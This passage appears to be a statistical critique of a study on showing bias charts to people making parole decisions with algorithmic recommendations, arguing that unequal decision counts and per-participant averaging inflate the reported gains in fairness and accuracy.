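Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, so they were not deciding by coin toss. But nothing in the table suggests that the charts made anyone fairer. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions in a simulation before the study, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. Such an effect would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank, although the charts were about race.

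The study's other main finding has a similar weakness. The share of parole denials that were correct, averaged over participants, rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended and 60% of all decisions made alone were correct, so more than half of the denials made alone must have been correct. The average is as low as 45% only because each participant's percentage counts equally, even if they denied parole to just one or two people. Percentages based on so few denials can be extreme, and extreme percentages are more common with 8 decisions than with 32.

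The charts also lowered participants' rating of how easy the system was to use, from 73 out of 100 with recommendations alone to 65. When asked which group the bias harmed, participants answered correctly 60% of the time. A study that gave everyone the same number of decisions in each condition, as Goyal and colleagues did before and after their warnings, would show whether the charts have any benefit to weigh against the lower rating.
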